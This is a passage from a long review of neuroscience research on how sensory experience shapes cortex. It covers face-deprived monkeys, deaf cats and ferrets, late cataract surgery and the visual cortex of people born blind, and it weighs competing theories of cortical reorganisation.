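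The map's arrangement can change too. Pinwheel centres, which the ferrets' maps also had, usually lie near the middle of a region that favours one eye. *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* (2016) reports that the centres moved towards the regions' borders in cats that wore lenses that biased each eye towards a different tilt.

Even a close match between cortex and input need not come from the animal's own experience. Natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones, and V1 devotes more space to them. But *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* reports that this bias in V1 shrinks in young ferrets after their eyes open, and that it is stronger in animals reared in the dark than in those with visual experience.

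In 1997, Michael Weliky and Lawrence Katz bypassed vision by implanting electrodes in young ferrets and making the fibres of an optic nerve fire together in bursts. Sharma and colleagues contrasted this experiment with their own. The bursts added activity but carried no information about edges, because all the fibres fired at once. They disrupted the cells' orientation tuning but not the map, which suggests that the pattern of firing normally shapes that tuning.

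### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

V1 processes simple features such as edges. Category-selective regions, which are patches of cortex that respond more to one kind of thing than to others, lie further along the visual pathway. Adult macaques have several face patches along the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. Their locations are so similar across monkeys that many researchers took the patches to be innate.

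Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, tested this by raising three macaques without letting them see faces, except in pictures during testing. Laboratory staff wearing welders' masks fed and played with them several times a day. The monkeys had toys and furry surrogates that moved. They lived behind a curtain in a larger monkey room, where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. They seemed lively and curious throughout, and later joined normal social groups. Testing took up at most two hours a week. The monkeys saw their first pictures of faces only after 90 days of age, and blocks of faces in the brain scanner only after 150 days or more.

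Four control monkeys raised among other monkeys all had clear face patches in the usual places by 200 days of age. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent patches or none at all. To check for a faint but stable pattern, Arcaro and colleagues compared each monkey's scans from different days, leaving out the parts of the cortex that preferred objects to faces. The correlation between scans averaged 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys. In the deprived monkeys, the cortex where face patches normally form still responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects.

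The deprived monkeys still had regions for bodies and scenes in roughly the normal places, and strong regions for hands, which they saw every day. Their hand regions averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. The strongest hand responses were also deep in the groove, where hand regions normally lie, so hand regions had probably not taken over the space face regions normally occupy.

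Inattention to faces in the scanner is unlikely to explain so large an effect in the deprived monkeys, because Arcaro and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how strongly V1 responded to faces and hands. The study had only three deprived monkeys, so the exact size of the effect means little, but all three lacked normal face patches.

It is harder to say whether the patches never formed or formed and were then lost. Arcaro and colleagues allow for both when they write that experience is necessary for "formation, or maintenance". Evidence from normal infants favours the first possibility. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned four macaques repeatedly from early infancy. At about one month, the future face patches responded more to films of monkeys than to films of scenery, but blotting out the monkeys' faces made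 no significant difference. Selectivity for faces themselves appeared by about 200 days, mostly because responses to everything else declined. Arcaro and Livingstone acknowledge, however, that other researchers have found individual face-selective cells in macaques under six weeks old, which a scanner could miss.

### Experience acting on maps

Arcaro and Livingstone attribute the consistent locations of face patches, like those of the symbol patches described earlier, to the maps of visual space that a monkey has at birth. They found these maps throughout the visual system of newborn macaques, including the regions where face patches later develop (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017). Cells in the parts of a map that represent the centre of gaze have small receptive fields, so they respond best to fine detail and short, curved contours. Cells in the parts that represent the edges of the visual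 field respond best to larger shapes and long, straight lines.

A young monkey looks straight at faces, so their images repeatedly fall on the central part of the map. Cells there that already respond to round shapes become more responsive to faces and less responsive to other round things that the monkey rarely sees or doesn't care about. Buildings and landscapes extend to the edges of the visual field, which would explain why scene regions develop in the outer part of the map. On this account, nothing in the cortex has to specify faces in advance. The deprived monkeys fit the account well, since their maps of visual space were normal and their hand and scene regions were in the usual parts of those maps.

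The account depends on where monkeys look, so Arcaro and colleagues also tracked their gaze. In 19 pictures showing both faces and hands, all four control monkeys looked more at the faces and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The controls' preference appeared well before their face patches did. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their lives.

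That conclusion is disputed. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, cites work by Sugita in which Japanese macaques raised without seeing faces reportedly preferred them anyway. Arcaro and colleagues reply that the preference was not statistically significant in Sugita's deprived animals. But *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* reports that, from birth, infants preferred faces of their own species to those of other species. Monkeys may therefore have some inborn attraction to faces or to simple features of faces, but if so, it was not enough to give the deprived monkeys normal face patches or to keep them looking at faces.

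The monkeys also affect their own input by where they look, so the input isn't fully separate from the learner. A monkey that finds faces rewarding will look at them more, which changes the statistics of what reaches its cortex. In the notation used earlier, R affects X. The welders' masks removed both the sight of faces and whatever an infant gains by watching them, such as warning of what someone is about to do, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two losses.

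Arcaro and Livingstone accept that simple shape features do not fully explain the selectivity of adult face regions, especially those towards the front of the brain. Face responses in people born blind, who have never directed their gaze at a face, are a harder problem for the account. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that an artificial network trained on photographs without faces still developed face-selective units, though less specific ones.

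### When the monkeys finally saw faces

After about a year, the deprived monkeys began to live with other monkeys and see faces all day. According to Arcaro and Livingstone, these monkeys' face regions never became as strong as those of normal monkeys. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning* (2025), Saloni Sharma (who was not involved in the ferret experiments) and Livingstone tested three such monkeys after two, three and five years of seeing faces. The monkeys with two and three years of experience still preferred to look at hands, but the one with five years had lost this preference.

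Recordings from single cells showed a more lasting difference. In the deprived monkeys, many cells responded to both faces and hands, whereas control monkeys had cells selective for faces alone. Sharma and Livingstone also showed the monkeys 18 individuals, each with a neutral and a threatening expression. From the control monkeys' cells, they could identify the individual regardless of expression, and the expression regardless of the individual. They found no significant tuning for identity or expression in the deprived monkeys.

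In a later account of this work, Sharma is more positive about recovery and reports that the monkeys acquired face selectivity after the deprivation ended. The mixed responses and the poor tuning for identity and expression remained. Late experience can evidently enable this part of the cortex to distinguish faces from objects, but several years of it did not produce normal tuning to differences between faces.

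### Deaf cats and partly deaf ferrets

Deafness removes a sense without redirecting any nerves. Some white cats are born deaf because of a genetic fault in the inner ear, and they are better than hearing cats at locating a light at the far edge of view and detecting slight movement. To test whether the unused auditory cortex was responsible, Stephen Lomber and colleagues cooled one patch of it at a time, which switches the patch off until it warms up. Makin and Krakauer describe the results of this experiment and of a related one on cats deafened eight days after birth.

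| Area cooled | Its usual role | Effect on vision in deaf cats |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior auditory field | locating sounds | advantage in locating lights disappeared |
| Dorsal zone | spatial hearing | advantage in detecting movement disappeared |
| Auditory field of the anterior ectosylvian sulcus | locating sounds | almost no lights located on the opposite side |
| A1 | basic processing of sound | no significant effect |

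Cooling these areas did not impair vision in hearing cats. The higher auditory areas of deaf cats therefore contributed to vision, and they did for lights roughly what they normally do for sounds. This fits poorly with the idea that input decides what cortex does, because the type of task stayed the same even though the input came from another sense.

*Functional and structural changes throughout the auditory system*, a 2013 review, suggests that the area in the third row had replaced the visual area that normally does this job. But Makin and Krakauer point out that cooling that visual area also abolished the response to lights in both deaf and hearing cats. The auditory area probably depends on signals that visual cortex has already processed.

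Much of the wiring behind this seems to be the same as in hearing cats. Barone, Lacassagne and Kral (2013), in *Reorganization of the Connectivity of Cortical Field DZ in Congenitally Deaf Cat*, traced connections in two deaf and two hearing cats. In the deaf cats, the dorsal zone had some extra fibres from visual and touch areas, and A1 had a few from a visual part of the thalamus. Most of these were a small fraction of the total. The dorsal zone contains some visually responsive cells even in hearing cats, so deafness may largely have strengthened what was already there.

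A1 seemed unchanged in the cats only because their tasks were visual. In *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, Meredith and Allman (2012) gave three ferrets drugs that damage the inner ear. The ferrets were 49 days old, so they had been able to hear for a few weeks, but their auditory cortex had not yet matured. After the treatment, the quietest clicks they could hear were 65 to 85 decibels, compared with about 15 for normal ferrets. Three to five months later, the researchers recorded from 132 cells in the core auditory cortex, which consists of A1 and the anterior auditory field. Of these, 62% responded to both sound and touch, and another 10% to touch alone. In normal ferrets, one cell in 100 responded to touch. They found no cells in the core that responded to visual stimuli.

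The apparent conversion of auditory cortex may have happened outside the cortex. Tracers showed no substantial new connections from touch areas or from the thalamic relay for touch. Meredith and Allman suspect the change occurred in the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem, the first station on the auditory route, which receives some touch signals even in normal animals and more after hearing loss. The effects of any change there will reach A1 through the usual auditory pathway. This would explain why every touch-sensitive cell responded to the face and why most responded to both sides of the body, which is unusual in touch cortex.

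The touch responses had no obvious map, and Meredith and Allman did not test whether the ferrets used them. They suggest that such changes may even be harmful and contribute to conditions like tinnitus. By Makin and Krakauer's criteria, the ferrets' core auditory cortex had a new input but was not shown to perform a new computation or to use the input in behaviour. Ferrets deafened as adults showed much the same result, so a change in what cortex responds to does not always depend on a critical period.

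### Sight after years of blindness

Some children are born with cataracts dense enough to block all but blurred light. Surgeons can remove them years later, after the visual system has developed with almost no patterned input. Makin and Krakauer report that children treated as late as age 12 perceive some visual information immediately, which suggests that other senses had not fully taken over the visual cortex. The children also see the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal when they lie across converging rails, so the illusion evidently does not require years of looking at roads and railways.

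Soon after surgery, the children see better than newborns in some ways. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, a 2025 study, notes that their vision is sharper than a newborn's, though less sharp than normal, and that their sensitivity to colour reaches normal levels within days. The retina has continued to mature without clear images. But they have trouble recognising faces and seeing the overall direction of a scattered group of moving dots, tasks that require combining information across a wide area.

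Some of this recovers slowly. *Increase in Neural Conduction Speed Following Treatment for Extended Visual Deprivation* (2026) reports that the brain's response to visual stimuli was delayed at first but approached normal adult timing within a year of treatment. This improvement was nearly ten times slower than in infancy.

Face processing partly recovers, but some damage lasts. Ossandón, Rossion and colleagues (2025) showed people six images a second, with a face as every fifth image, and looked for brain activity that rose and fell 1.2 times a second, the rate at which faces appeared. People treated for cataracts present from birth had this response, so their brains were distinguishing faces from objects, but it was smaller and later than normal. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2024) similarly found that in people deprived of vision early in life, the higher visual cortex sorted images into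 categories in a typical way, while the early visual cortex, which includes V1, was permanently affected.

The face-deprived monkeys and these people were deprived in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The monkeys lacked only faces in an otherwise rich visual world, and they had normal maps but impaired higher visual areas. The people had no clear vision at first, then saw everything, including faces. The two groups' lasting problems are more similar than this comparison suggests, since both can respond to faces as a category but have difficulty with finer distinctions between them.

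Missing even the first few months of vision can leave a person unable to tell apart faces that differ only in the spacing of the eyes and mouth. Babies with normal sight are also very poor at this. Input can therefore matter long before the ability that depends on it appears, and the deficit would not show up on a test given soon after the deprivation.

### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant restores some hearing by converting sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. Makin and Krakauer describe recordings from the dorsal zone of adult cats that were born deaf and then received implants. Cells there responded to the implant much as they did in hearing cats, and far more of them responded to the implant than to vision. So the dorsal zone had kept its capacity for hearing, even though it had helped deaf cats detect movement.

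Children born deaf can learn to understand speech with a cochlear implant. Those who receive one before their first birthday benefit substantially, and those older than seven can still gain a reasonable amount of hearing. Makin and Krakauer take this as evidence that the auditory system keeps its basic organisation without sound. That seems right, but timing still matters. If a child who receives an implant at seven has a poorer outcome, this could reflect the state of the auditory cortex or the learning missed during years without spoken language.

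### The same input at a different age

The cleanest comparison of ages comes from monkeys learning symbols. In *Behavioral and anatomical consequences of early versus late symbol training in macaques*, Srihasam, Mandeville and colleagues (2012) gave young and adult macaques the same intensive training. Only the young ones developed patches of cortex selective for the symbols, and they became more fluent at using them. The adults also learned the task, so their brains could still change, but the same training changed them differently.

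One possible reason is that the learning rule changes. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe how experience gradually removes NMDA receptors, which help connections change strength, from the synapses where thalamic fibres reach the primary sensory areas. Those connections then become hard to alter, while others within the cortex remain flexible. They regard this loss of flexibility as the only defining feature of a critical period. They reject the usual view that vision has little effect until about a week after the eyes open, because the supporting experiments measured only which eye each cell favoured. If the eye on the opposite side of the head from the recorded cells is closed during that first week, responses to it still mature fairly normally, but responses to the open eye are held back. The balance therefore does not shift towards the open eye, so this measure does not detect the effect.

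The brain does not lose all its flexibility at once. *Amblyopia in 2026*, a review of the condition often known as lazy eye, favours a gradual decline over a sharp cut-off. The monkey that overcame its preference for hands after five years also fits this view better.

Another possible reason is that an older learner has already learned something else. The face-deprived monkeys had spent a year learning about hands before they first saw other monkeys' faces, and their later mixture of face and hand responses may reflect that earlier learning. In the earlier notation, a change in the learning rule is a change in U, and the effect of learning about hands first comes from S, the order of presentation. Young and old animals usually differ in both U and S.

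The late-sighted children may have missed a useful order of input as well as years of it. Newborns have blurred vision, so they first learn from coarse patterns spread over wide areas. Their vision sharpens over months, whereas children treated late start with much sharper images. The simulations in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* suggest that skipping the blurred stage can itself cause lasting problems with tasks like recognising faces. But many of the same problems would be expected if a critical period had simply closed before treatment. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing children who had almost no pattern vision before surgery with children of the same age whose cataracts let them see about as well as a newborn. If the blurred stage is what matters, the second group should recognise faces better.

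## The visual cortex of people born blind

Children who have cataract surgery begin to see late, but many other people born blind never see at all. If the cause is in their eyes or optic nerves, their visual cortex is undamaged but has received almost no visual signals. More than a third of the primate cortex has some part in vision, so this is a large area. Sounds, touch and language all activate it. Researchers call this a cross-modal response, meaning activity that one sense evokes in an area that normally serves another.

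No surgeon has redirected nerve fibres in these people, so the signals must reach the visual cortex by routes that exist in everyone or that develop because of the blindness. It is less clear what the visual cortex does with them. Some areas seem to do their usual job with signals from another sense, while others respond to grammar and arithmetic, which have no obvious connection with seeing.

### What scanners and magnetic pulses can show

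Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a huge number of cells. The simplest analysis averages the activity across an area during one task and compares it with rest or another task. Makin and Krakauer stress that a higher average proves little. Signals from hearing and touch may reach everyone's visual cortex, where inhibition keeps them faint. Inhibition usually weakens in cortex that has lost its input, so activity would then rise in blind people without any new input or computation.

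Pattern analysis is more informative. Researchers train a program on some of a person's scans to distinguish the voxel patterns that different sounds, such as barking and hammering, produce in a brain area. They then test it on scans it has not seen. If it does better than chance, information about the difference between the sounds reaches that area, though the rest of the brain may not use it. Researchers can also measure how similar the patterns for different things are. These relations are the area's representation of the things, and researchers can compare them between people who saw the things and people who heard them.

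Researchers use transcranial magnetic stimulation to test whether a person needs a brain area for a task. A coil at the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses that disturb the cortex underneath. In the best-known experiment, pulses at the back of the head doubled the errors that blind people made when reading Braille, a script of raised dots, compared with pulses into the air. Makin and Krakauer doubt that this shows the visual cortex had taken on touch, because the pulses did more harm there than over the touch cortex for the reading hand. Later work found that stimulation over V1 also interferes with understanding words, so the Braille errors may have had nothing to do with touch.

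This second point weakens the case that V1 had become a touch area, but if V1 helps blind people understand words, it has moved even further from its usual role. They also object, more generally, that the effects of repeated pulses spread along nerve connections, so the errors may arise in an area the coil was not aimed at. This would undermine both interpretations.

### Areas that sort sounds as they would sort images

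The ventral occipito-temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain towards the back, contains many of the category-selective regions described earlier. In sighted people, it represents living things differently from non-living things. Mattioni, Rezk and colleagues (2020), in *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, tested whether this organization requires vision. They used eight categories from four broad groups: animals, humans, small objects that can be handled, and large objects and places. They played sounds from these categories to 16 people who had been blind from early in life and to 17 sighted people, and showed pictures to another 16 sighted people. They then used a program to distinguish the categories, two at a time, from the participants' brain activity, so guessing would be right half the time.

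| Average accuracy | Sighted people, pictures | Blind people, sounds | Sighted people, sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 69% | 55% | 51% (no better than chance) |
| Ventral occipito-temporal cortex | 71% | 57% | 54% |

The program's accuracy for sounds was low, but it told some pairs of categories apart more easily than others. Mattioni and colleagues compared the pattern across all 28 pairs between groups. In the ventral cortex, the pattern for sighted people seeing pictures had a correlation of 0.34 with the pattern for blind people hearing sounds, but only 0.10 with the pattern for sighted people hearing sounds. Blind people's responses to sounds were therefore organised more like sighted people's responses to pictures than sighted people's responses to sounds were.

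Animals were the main exception. The broadest division in the sighted viewers was between living and non-living things, but in the blind listeners it was between humans and everything else, including animals, tools and places. Fewer voxels responded most strongly to animals in the blind listeners than in the sighted viewers. People may learn more about animals from sight than from hearing, though the experiment did not test this.

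The sound of a hammer and a photograph of one have hardly any statistics in common, so similar representations cannot come from similar regularities in the raw signals. Mattioni and colleagues tested whether the ventral cortex in blind people grouped sounds by acoustic features such as pitch, and found that it grouped them by category instead. The relevant regularities are probably about the things themselves, such as that tools are for handling and that people talk. The ventral cortex might extract these regularities itself, or it might receive them from areas that have already identified the sound's source.

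An earlier experiment, *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017), also found this category layout in 14 people born blind, who listened to sounds of faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Their response patterns to these sounds could predict sighted people's responses to pictures of the same categories.

### Faces explored by touch

In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) studied the fusiform face area, a patch of the brain near the base of the skull that responds much more to faces than to other things. They used touch because a sound such as laughter reveals that a face is present but little about its shape. According to MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*, they mounted 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a turntable so that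 people could feel each one while lying in the scanner.

In sighted people, this area responded more to touching faces than to touching the other objects, though less than it does to seeing faces. They may have been picturing what they felt. The 15 people who reported being blind from birth could not have been doing this, yet they showed a preference for faces in the same place and of similar strength. Seven of them also heard sounds, and the same areas responded more to laughing and chewing than to other sounds.

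Ratan Murty and colleagues then tested three explanations for the area's consistent location. Two of them, signals from the centre of gaze and a preference for curved shapes, also appear in Arcaro and Livingstone's account of monkeys. The blind participants had never had signals from the centre of gaze, and when they handled cubes, spheres and eggs, the area showed no preference for the curved ones. The third explanation is that the area's location depends on its connections. To test this, they used functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two brain areas, which can occur without a direct nerve connection. A model trained on sighted people to predict a voxel's preference for faces from its functional connectivity could also predict where the preference lay in blind people, and a model trained on blind people could do the same for sighted people.

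Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher, concluded that the brain does not wire itself "just by taking perceptual information and doing statistics on the input", and that connections present at birth constrain it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because the participants were adults. After an area has processed faces for decades, its correlations with other areas may result from that use rather than from connections present at birth. Kanwisher says only that the connections are "perhaps" a cause.

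The result also doesn't show that the preference for faces is innate. Neuroskeptic points out in *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* that people born blind have touched faces, even if only their own and a few others. That limited experience is a problem for the theory that the area specialises in whatever a person has become expert at through long practice.

### Grammar, arithmetic and self-control

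*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a second set of findings, which are harder to describe as the visual cortex doing its usual job with input from another sense. In people born blind, parts of the visual cortex become active when they listen to speech and decide what words mean or think of a verb to go with a noun. The response is stronger for sentences with more complex grammar, and people with a stronger response do better on grammar tests. Other parts respond to spoken arithmetic, more strongly when the equations are harder. Still others respond when a person has to hold back an action, for example by not pressing a button when a rare sound interrupts a series of common ones.

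The response to speech appears early in life. Trafton reports in *The Plastic Brain* that researchers have found it in blind children. *Semantic coding in the occipital cortex of early blind individuals* compares magnetic recordings of brain activity from 12 people blind from early in life and 14 sighted people. The average brain response to spoken words followed a similar course over time in both groups, but only the blind group had a sustained enhancement.

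Harder tasks of almost any kind demand more attention, which makes the effects of difficulty hard to interpret. A network of frontal and parietal areas responds to demanding tasks in general. According to *The visual cortex in the blind but not the auditory cortex*, a conference poster from 2026, large parts of the visual cortex behave like this network in blind people. They became active when people updated a list in memory, made difficult decisions by touch or judged durations. Such an area would respond more to harder equations even if it did no arithmetic. But this can't be the whole explanation, since language, memory and control activate partly different areas within the visual cortex.

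The same researchers also tested people who became deaf early in life and found no comparable effect in the auditory cortex. This suggests that an area's position and connections limit what it can be used for, since otherwise the auditory cortex would be expected to take on general demands too. The difference could also arise because deafness and blindness affect people's lives differently.

### Three accounts

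On the first account, each area specialises in a kind of task, such as locating things or recognising shapes, and does it with whatever sense supplies the information. Xiao and colleagues trace this to two constraints: local circuits suit particular features, and early connections link each area to the networks that use its results. The findings on sound categories and touched faces are the best evidence for this account. An upper part of the visual cortex that normally deals with space also helps blind people to locate sounds, and V5/MT, which normally detects visual motion, responds to moving sounds and touches. The account also fits well with the finding that the higher auditory areas of deaf cats helped with visual versions of their usual tasks. It does not fit the findings on grammar, since no visual task is obviously equivalent to processing grammar.

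Marina Bedny proposed the second account in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017). Pluripotent stem cells can become many kinds of cell, and Bedny proposes that young cortex can similarly take on a wide range of functions, and that the input an area receives determines which function it takes on. When no signals arrive from the eyes through the thalamus, signals from language and reasoning networks dominate the visual cortex, and it becomes part of those networks. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, put more weight on the connections that already exist at birth and on what blind people need to do.

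Bedny's account predicts that losing sight early matters more than losing it as an adult. Xiao and colleagues find that this holds for speech and arithmetic, to which the visual cortex responds more strongly or more selectively in people born blind. But people who lost their sight later can also develop a response to voice identity in the fusiform cortex, and the ventral cortex represents sound categories in broadly similar ways in both groups. Early blindness seems to matter most for the abilities furthest from vision, roughly as Bedny would expect.

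Makin and Krakauer argue that blindness, like their other cases, only unmasks signals that reach the visual cortex in sighted people too. Consistent with this, Mattioni and colleagues found some information about sounds in the ventral cortex of sighted people. V5/MT carries information about sounds and touches in sighted people too. After sighted people learned to read Braille by touch, their "visual" word area responded to it.

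The best evidence for unmasking comes from even earlier in the visual pathway. In *Decoding Natural Sounds in Early “Visual” Cortex of Congenitally Blind Individuals*, Vetter, Bola and colleagues (2020) played three recordings to eight people born blind: birdsong by a stream, a crowd talking and traffic. A program identified the recording from activity in V1, V2 and V3 with 62% accuracy, where chance was 33%. Accuracy was 42% in ten sighted people who had heard the same sounds blindfolded. In both groups, it was higher in the parts of these areas that normally represent the edges of the visual field than in the parts that represent the centre. Sound therefore seems to reach these areas by the same route in both groups, but with more information getting through in blind people. Visual imagery can't explain these signals in people who have never seen, though it is the usual explanation in sighted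 people.

Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's three criteria as a reasonable test for reorganisation in the strict sense, though they use the word more loosely, without assuming that a new computation has appeared. But they don't think stronger existing signals can account for responses that vary with the type and difficulty of the task. They are not neutral here, since one of them, Tian, is also an author of the 2024 paper with Bedny. Makin and Krakauer would reply that the experiments on language and arithmetic have too many confounds to establish any new function in V1.

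The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what blind people's visual cortex computes, since even the unmasking account is consistent with it receiving more information from the other senses than sighted people's does. To refute that account, someone would have to find an area that computes something in blind people that it never computes in sighted people, and show that blind people depend on the result. The stimulation studies come closest to showing that dependence, but they can't show which area is responsible because the pulses spread.

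### What the visual cortex encodes about words

A brain area that responds to language may be responding to grammar or to the physical properties of what words name, such as the roundness of a ball. Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate these possibilities in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*. In the scanner, 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people heard nouns and verbs and changed them from singular to plural. Some words were concrete, some were abstract, and some were invented but had the endings of real nouns or verbs. An area that encodes grammar should distinguish nouns from verbs in all three sets. An area that encodes physical properties should do so only for the concrete words, because concrete verbs tend to name movements and concrete nouns objects.

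When Urbaniak and colleagues analysed all the words together, only V5/MT (the motion area) in the blind group distinguished nouns from verbs, with an accuracy of 54.3%. When they analysed the sets separately, accuracy in this area was 55.9% for concrete words and no better than chance for the others. They conclude that V5/MT encodes how much movement a word implies.

The effect is small, and it is unclear how much it has to do with blindness. The blind group did better than the sighted group over all the words, but the pattern across the three sets did not differ significantly between groups, and with outliers removed the sighted group showed a hint of the same effect. Several visual areas in the blind group also distinguished invented nouns from invented verbs, which fits less well with the idea that these areas encode physical properties, since invented words have none. Urbaniak and colleagues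 suggest that the odd words may have surprised participants.

*Semantic representations in the visual cortex of blind and sighted humans* reaches a similar conclusion using 20 concrete nouns. In both groups, the visual cortex responded similarly to words for things with similar physical properties. More abstract similarities, such as both things being alive, had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that higher areas send physical knowledge back to the visual cortex, where sighted people can use it to anticipate what they will see.

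Reviewers for the journal *eLife* called the evidence incomplete. The effect appeared for written words, including Braille, but not for spoken ones. In V1, where the theories disagree most, it appeared only in the blind group. Eleven of the 20 blind participants had residual vision, mostly light perception. One reviewer also objected that the experiment did not include grammar or equations, on which Bedny's case depends.

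That last objection applies to Urbaniak and colleagues too, since telling nouns from verbs is much simpler than working out the structure of a sentence. "The girl pushed the boy, who fell" and "The boy that the girl pushed fell" describe the same event, but the second is harder to follow. If the visual cortex responds more to the second, the physical content can't be the reason, though the extra effort could be.

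*Similar computational hierarchies for reading and speech in the occipital cortex* (Matuszewski, Bola and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment combining fMRI with timed magnetic pulses, in which the stages of reading and speech processing were arranged similarly in blind and sighted people. The work on single words therefore mostly favours the view that blindness strengthens processing the sighted brain already does. The findings on grammar remain the best reason to think that blindness may also do more than this.

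### Newborns as a baseline

Comparisons between blind and sighted adults don't show what either group's visual cortex was like at birth. The sighted pattern may be present at birth and altered by blindness, as people often assume when they say that blindness rewires the visual cortex, or the blind pattern could equally be the original one, which vision changes. Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* by comparing 30 adults born blind, 50 blindfolded sighted adults and 475 infants with a median age of 11 days.

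Tian and colleagues measured functional connectivity while participants had no task. They looked at V1 and at three secondary visual areas that they chose because these areas respond more in blind than in sighted adults to sentences, equations and holding back an action. For each area, they compared how strongly it was connected to the prefrontal cortex, which supports language, reasoning and control, and to the areas for hearing, touch and movement.

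| | Sighted adults | Blind adults | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary visual areas are more strongly coupled with | hearing, touch and movement areas | prefrontal cortex | prefrontal cortex |
| V1 is more strongly coupled with | hearing, touch and movement areas | prefrontal cortex | neither, clearly |
| Preference for prefrontal cortex in the same hemisphere | weak or absent | strong | weak or absent |

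In the secondary areas, the infants' overall pattern of connectivity correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and at 0.52 with that of sighted adults. In V1, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.59, which did not differ significantly. So in the secondary areas, much of the difference between blind and sighted adults seems to come from how vision changes the brains of sighted people. In V1, vision and blindness seem to shift the balance in opposite directions from an intermediate starting point.

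In their preference for one hemisphere, however, the infants resembled sighted adults, and the blind adults had changed. Tian and colleagues suspect the change comes from years of using the visual cortex for language, which mostly depends on one side of the brain. In blind adults, visual areas that respond to language are also coupled most strongly with prefrontal areas that respond to language, and likewise for arithmetic. The infants mostly lacked these matching pairs. In infants, all three visual areas were more strongly coupled with the prefrontal areas for arithmetic and control than with the one for language. The visual areas that respond to arithmetic in blind adults did have the strongest link to the prefrontal area for arithmetic, which may be the start of specialisation.

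Some infants had been born early and so had been able to see for longer, up to almost 20 weeks. This made no difference to their connectivity, so a few weeks of vision are apparently not enough to produce the sighted pattern. But the infants' median age was 11 days, so few can have had much visual experience, and the change could take months or years.

Two areas can also be correlated because a third drives both. Tian and colleagues also had to fit areas found in adults onto infants' much smaller brains, where the corresponding tissue may lie elsewhere. This misalignment alone could make the infants look less specialised, but it is less likely to explain the reversed balance, which appeared in all three secondary areas and in each random half of the infants.

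The result helps both Bedny and her critics. Bedny's account requires a route by which signals from the prefrontal cortex could dominate an unused visual area, and newborns seem to have one. But a route present from birth is not a new input in Makin and Krakauer's sense. It looks new only compared with sighted adults, in whom vision has weakened it.

Tian and colleagues leave open whether vision is instructive or permissive here. Seeing one's own hand move might strengthen the coupling between visual and movement areas because those areas are active together, or vision might only allow a change that would follow the same course whatever the child saw. Nobody can control the pattern of a child's visual activity as a test would require.

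The visual cortex differs from person to person, even among people who have all lacked vision since birth. *Stable individual plasticity patterns in blindness* describes eight people born blind who were scanned repeatedly over two years. Each person's V1 had a distinctive pattern of functional connectivity, stable enough for a program to identify the person from it. In Medical Xpress' *Study uncovers unique brain plasticity* (2024), the neuroscientist Ella Striem-Amit attributes this variety to experiences after birth. Differences already present at birth could also contribute, and scans of adults can't separate the two causes.

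### Maps without sight, and eyes with only rods

The internal layout of the visual cortex varies less than its long-range connectivity. In sighted people, parts of V1, V2 and V3 that represent the same place in the visual field have correlated activity even at rest. Xiao and colleagues report that blind people keep the main features of this arrangement, including the division between the centre and the edges of the visual field. The links from V1 to V2 and V3 keep it even in people born without eyes, who presumably had few or no retinal waves to learn from, so something other than retinal activity must be able to lay out the map.

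Blindness does alter the strength of these links. Neighbouring areas with direct nerve connections become more strongly correlated, while corresponding areas in the two hemispheres become less so. This weakening is greater in people who have been blind for longer.

Achromatopsia, a rare condition, provides a more local test. People who have it are born with working rods, the receptors for dim light, but without working cones. The centre of the retina contains only cones, so the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze receives no signals, while the cortex around it receives plenty. If cortex came to respond to whatever input was available nearby, this part of V1 should respond to signals from the surrounding retina.

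*Hierarchical cortical plasticity in congenital sight impairment* found no sign that the silent zone had filled in among people with achromatopsia, as had two other recent studies. The researchers used stimuli that only rods can detect, which gave the sighted comparison group a similar silent zone. Achromatopsia makes the eyes wander, which could blur the measurements, but among the ten people whose gaze the researchers could track, those with steadier eyes showed no more activity in the zone.

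Each voxel in V1 responded to a larger part of the visual field than in sighted people, so the map was coarser. V3, further along the pathway, seemed to sample smaller patches of V1 than usual, and its responses were about as fine as normal. The researchers suggest that V3 compensates for the coarse signals. One reviewer replied that sampling a smaller patch cannot restore detail that V1 has already lost, and another said that V3's apparent sampling could result from the visual signals alone, without any change in its connections. Nobody measured whether the change helps people to see. The stable map in V1 is the firmer result, and it counts against the idea that the nearest active input takes over unused cortex.

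### Blind people and face-deprived monkeys

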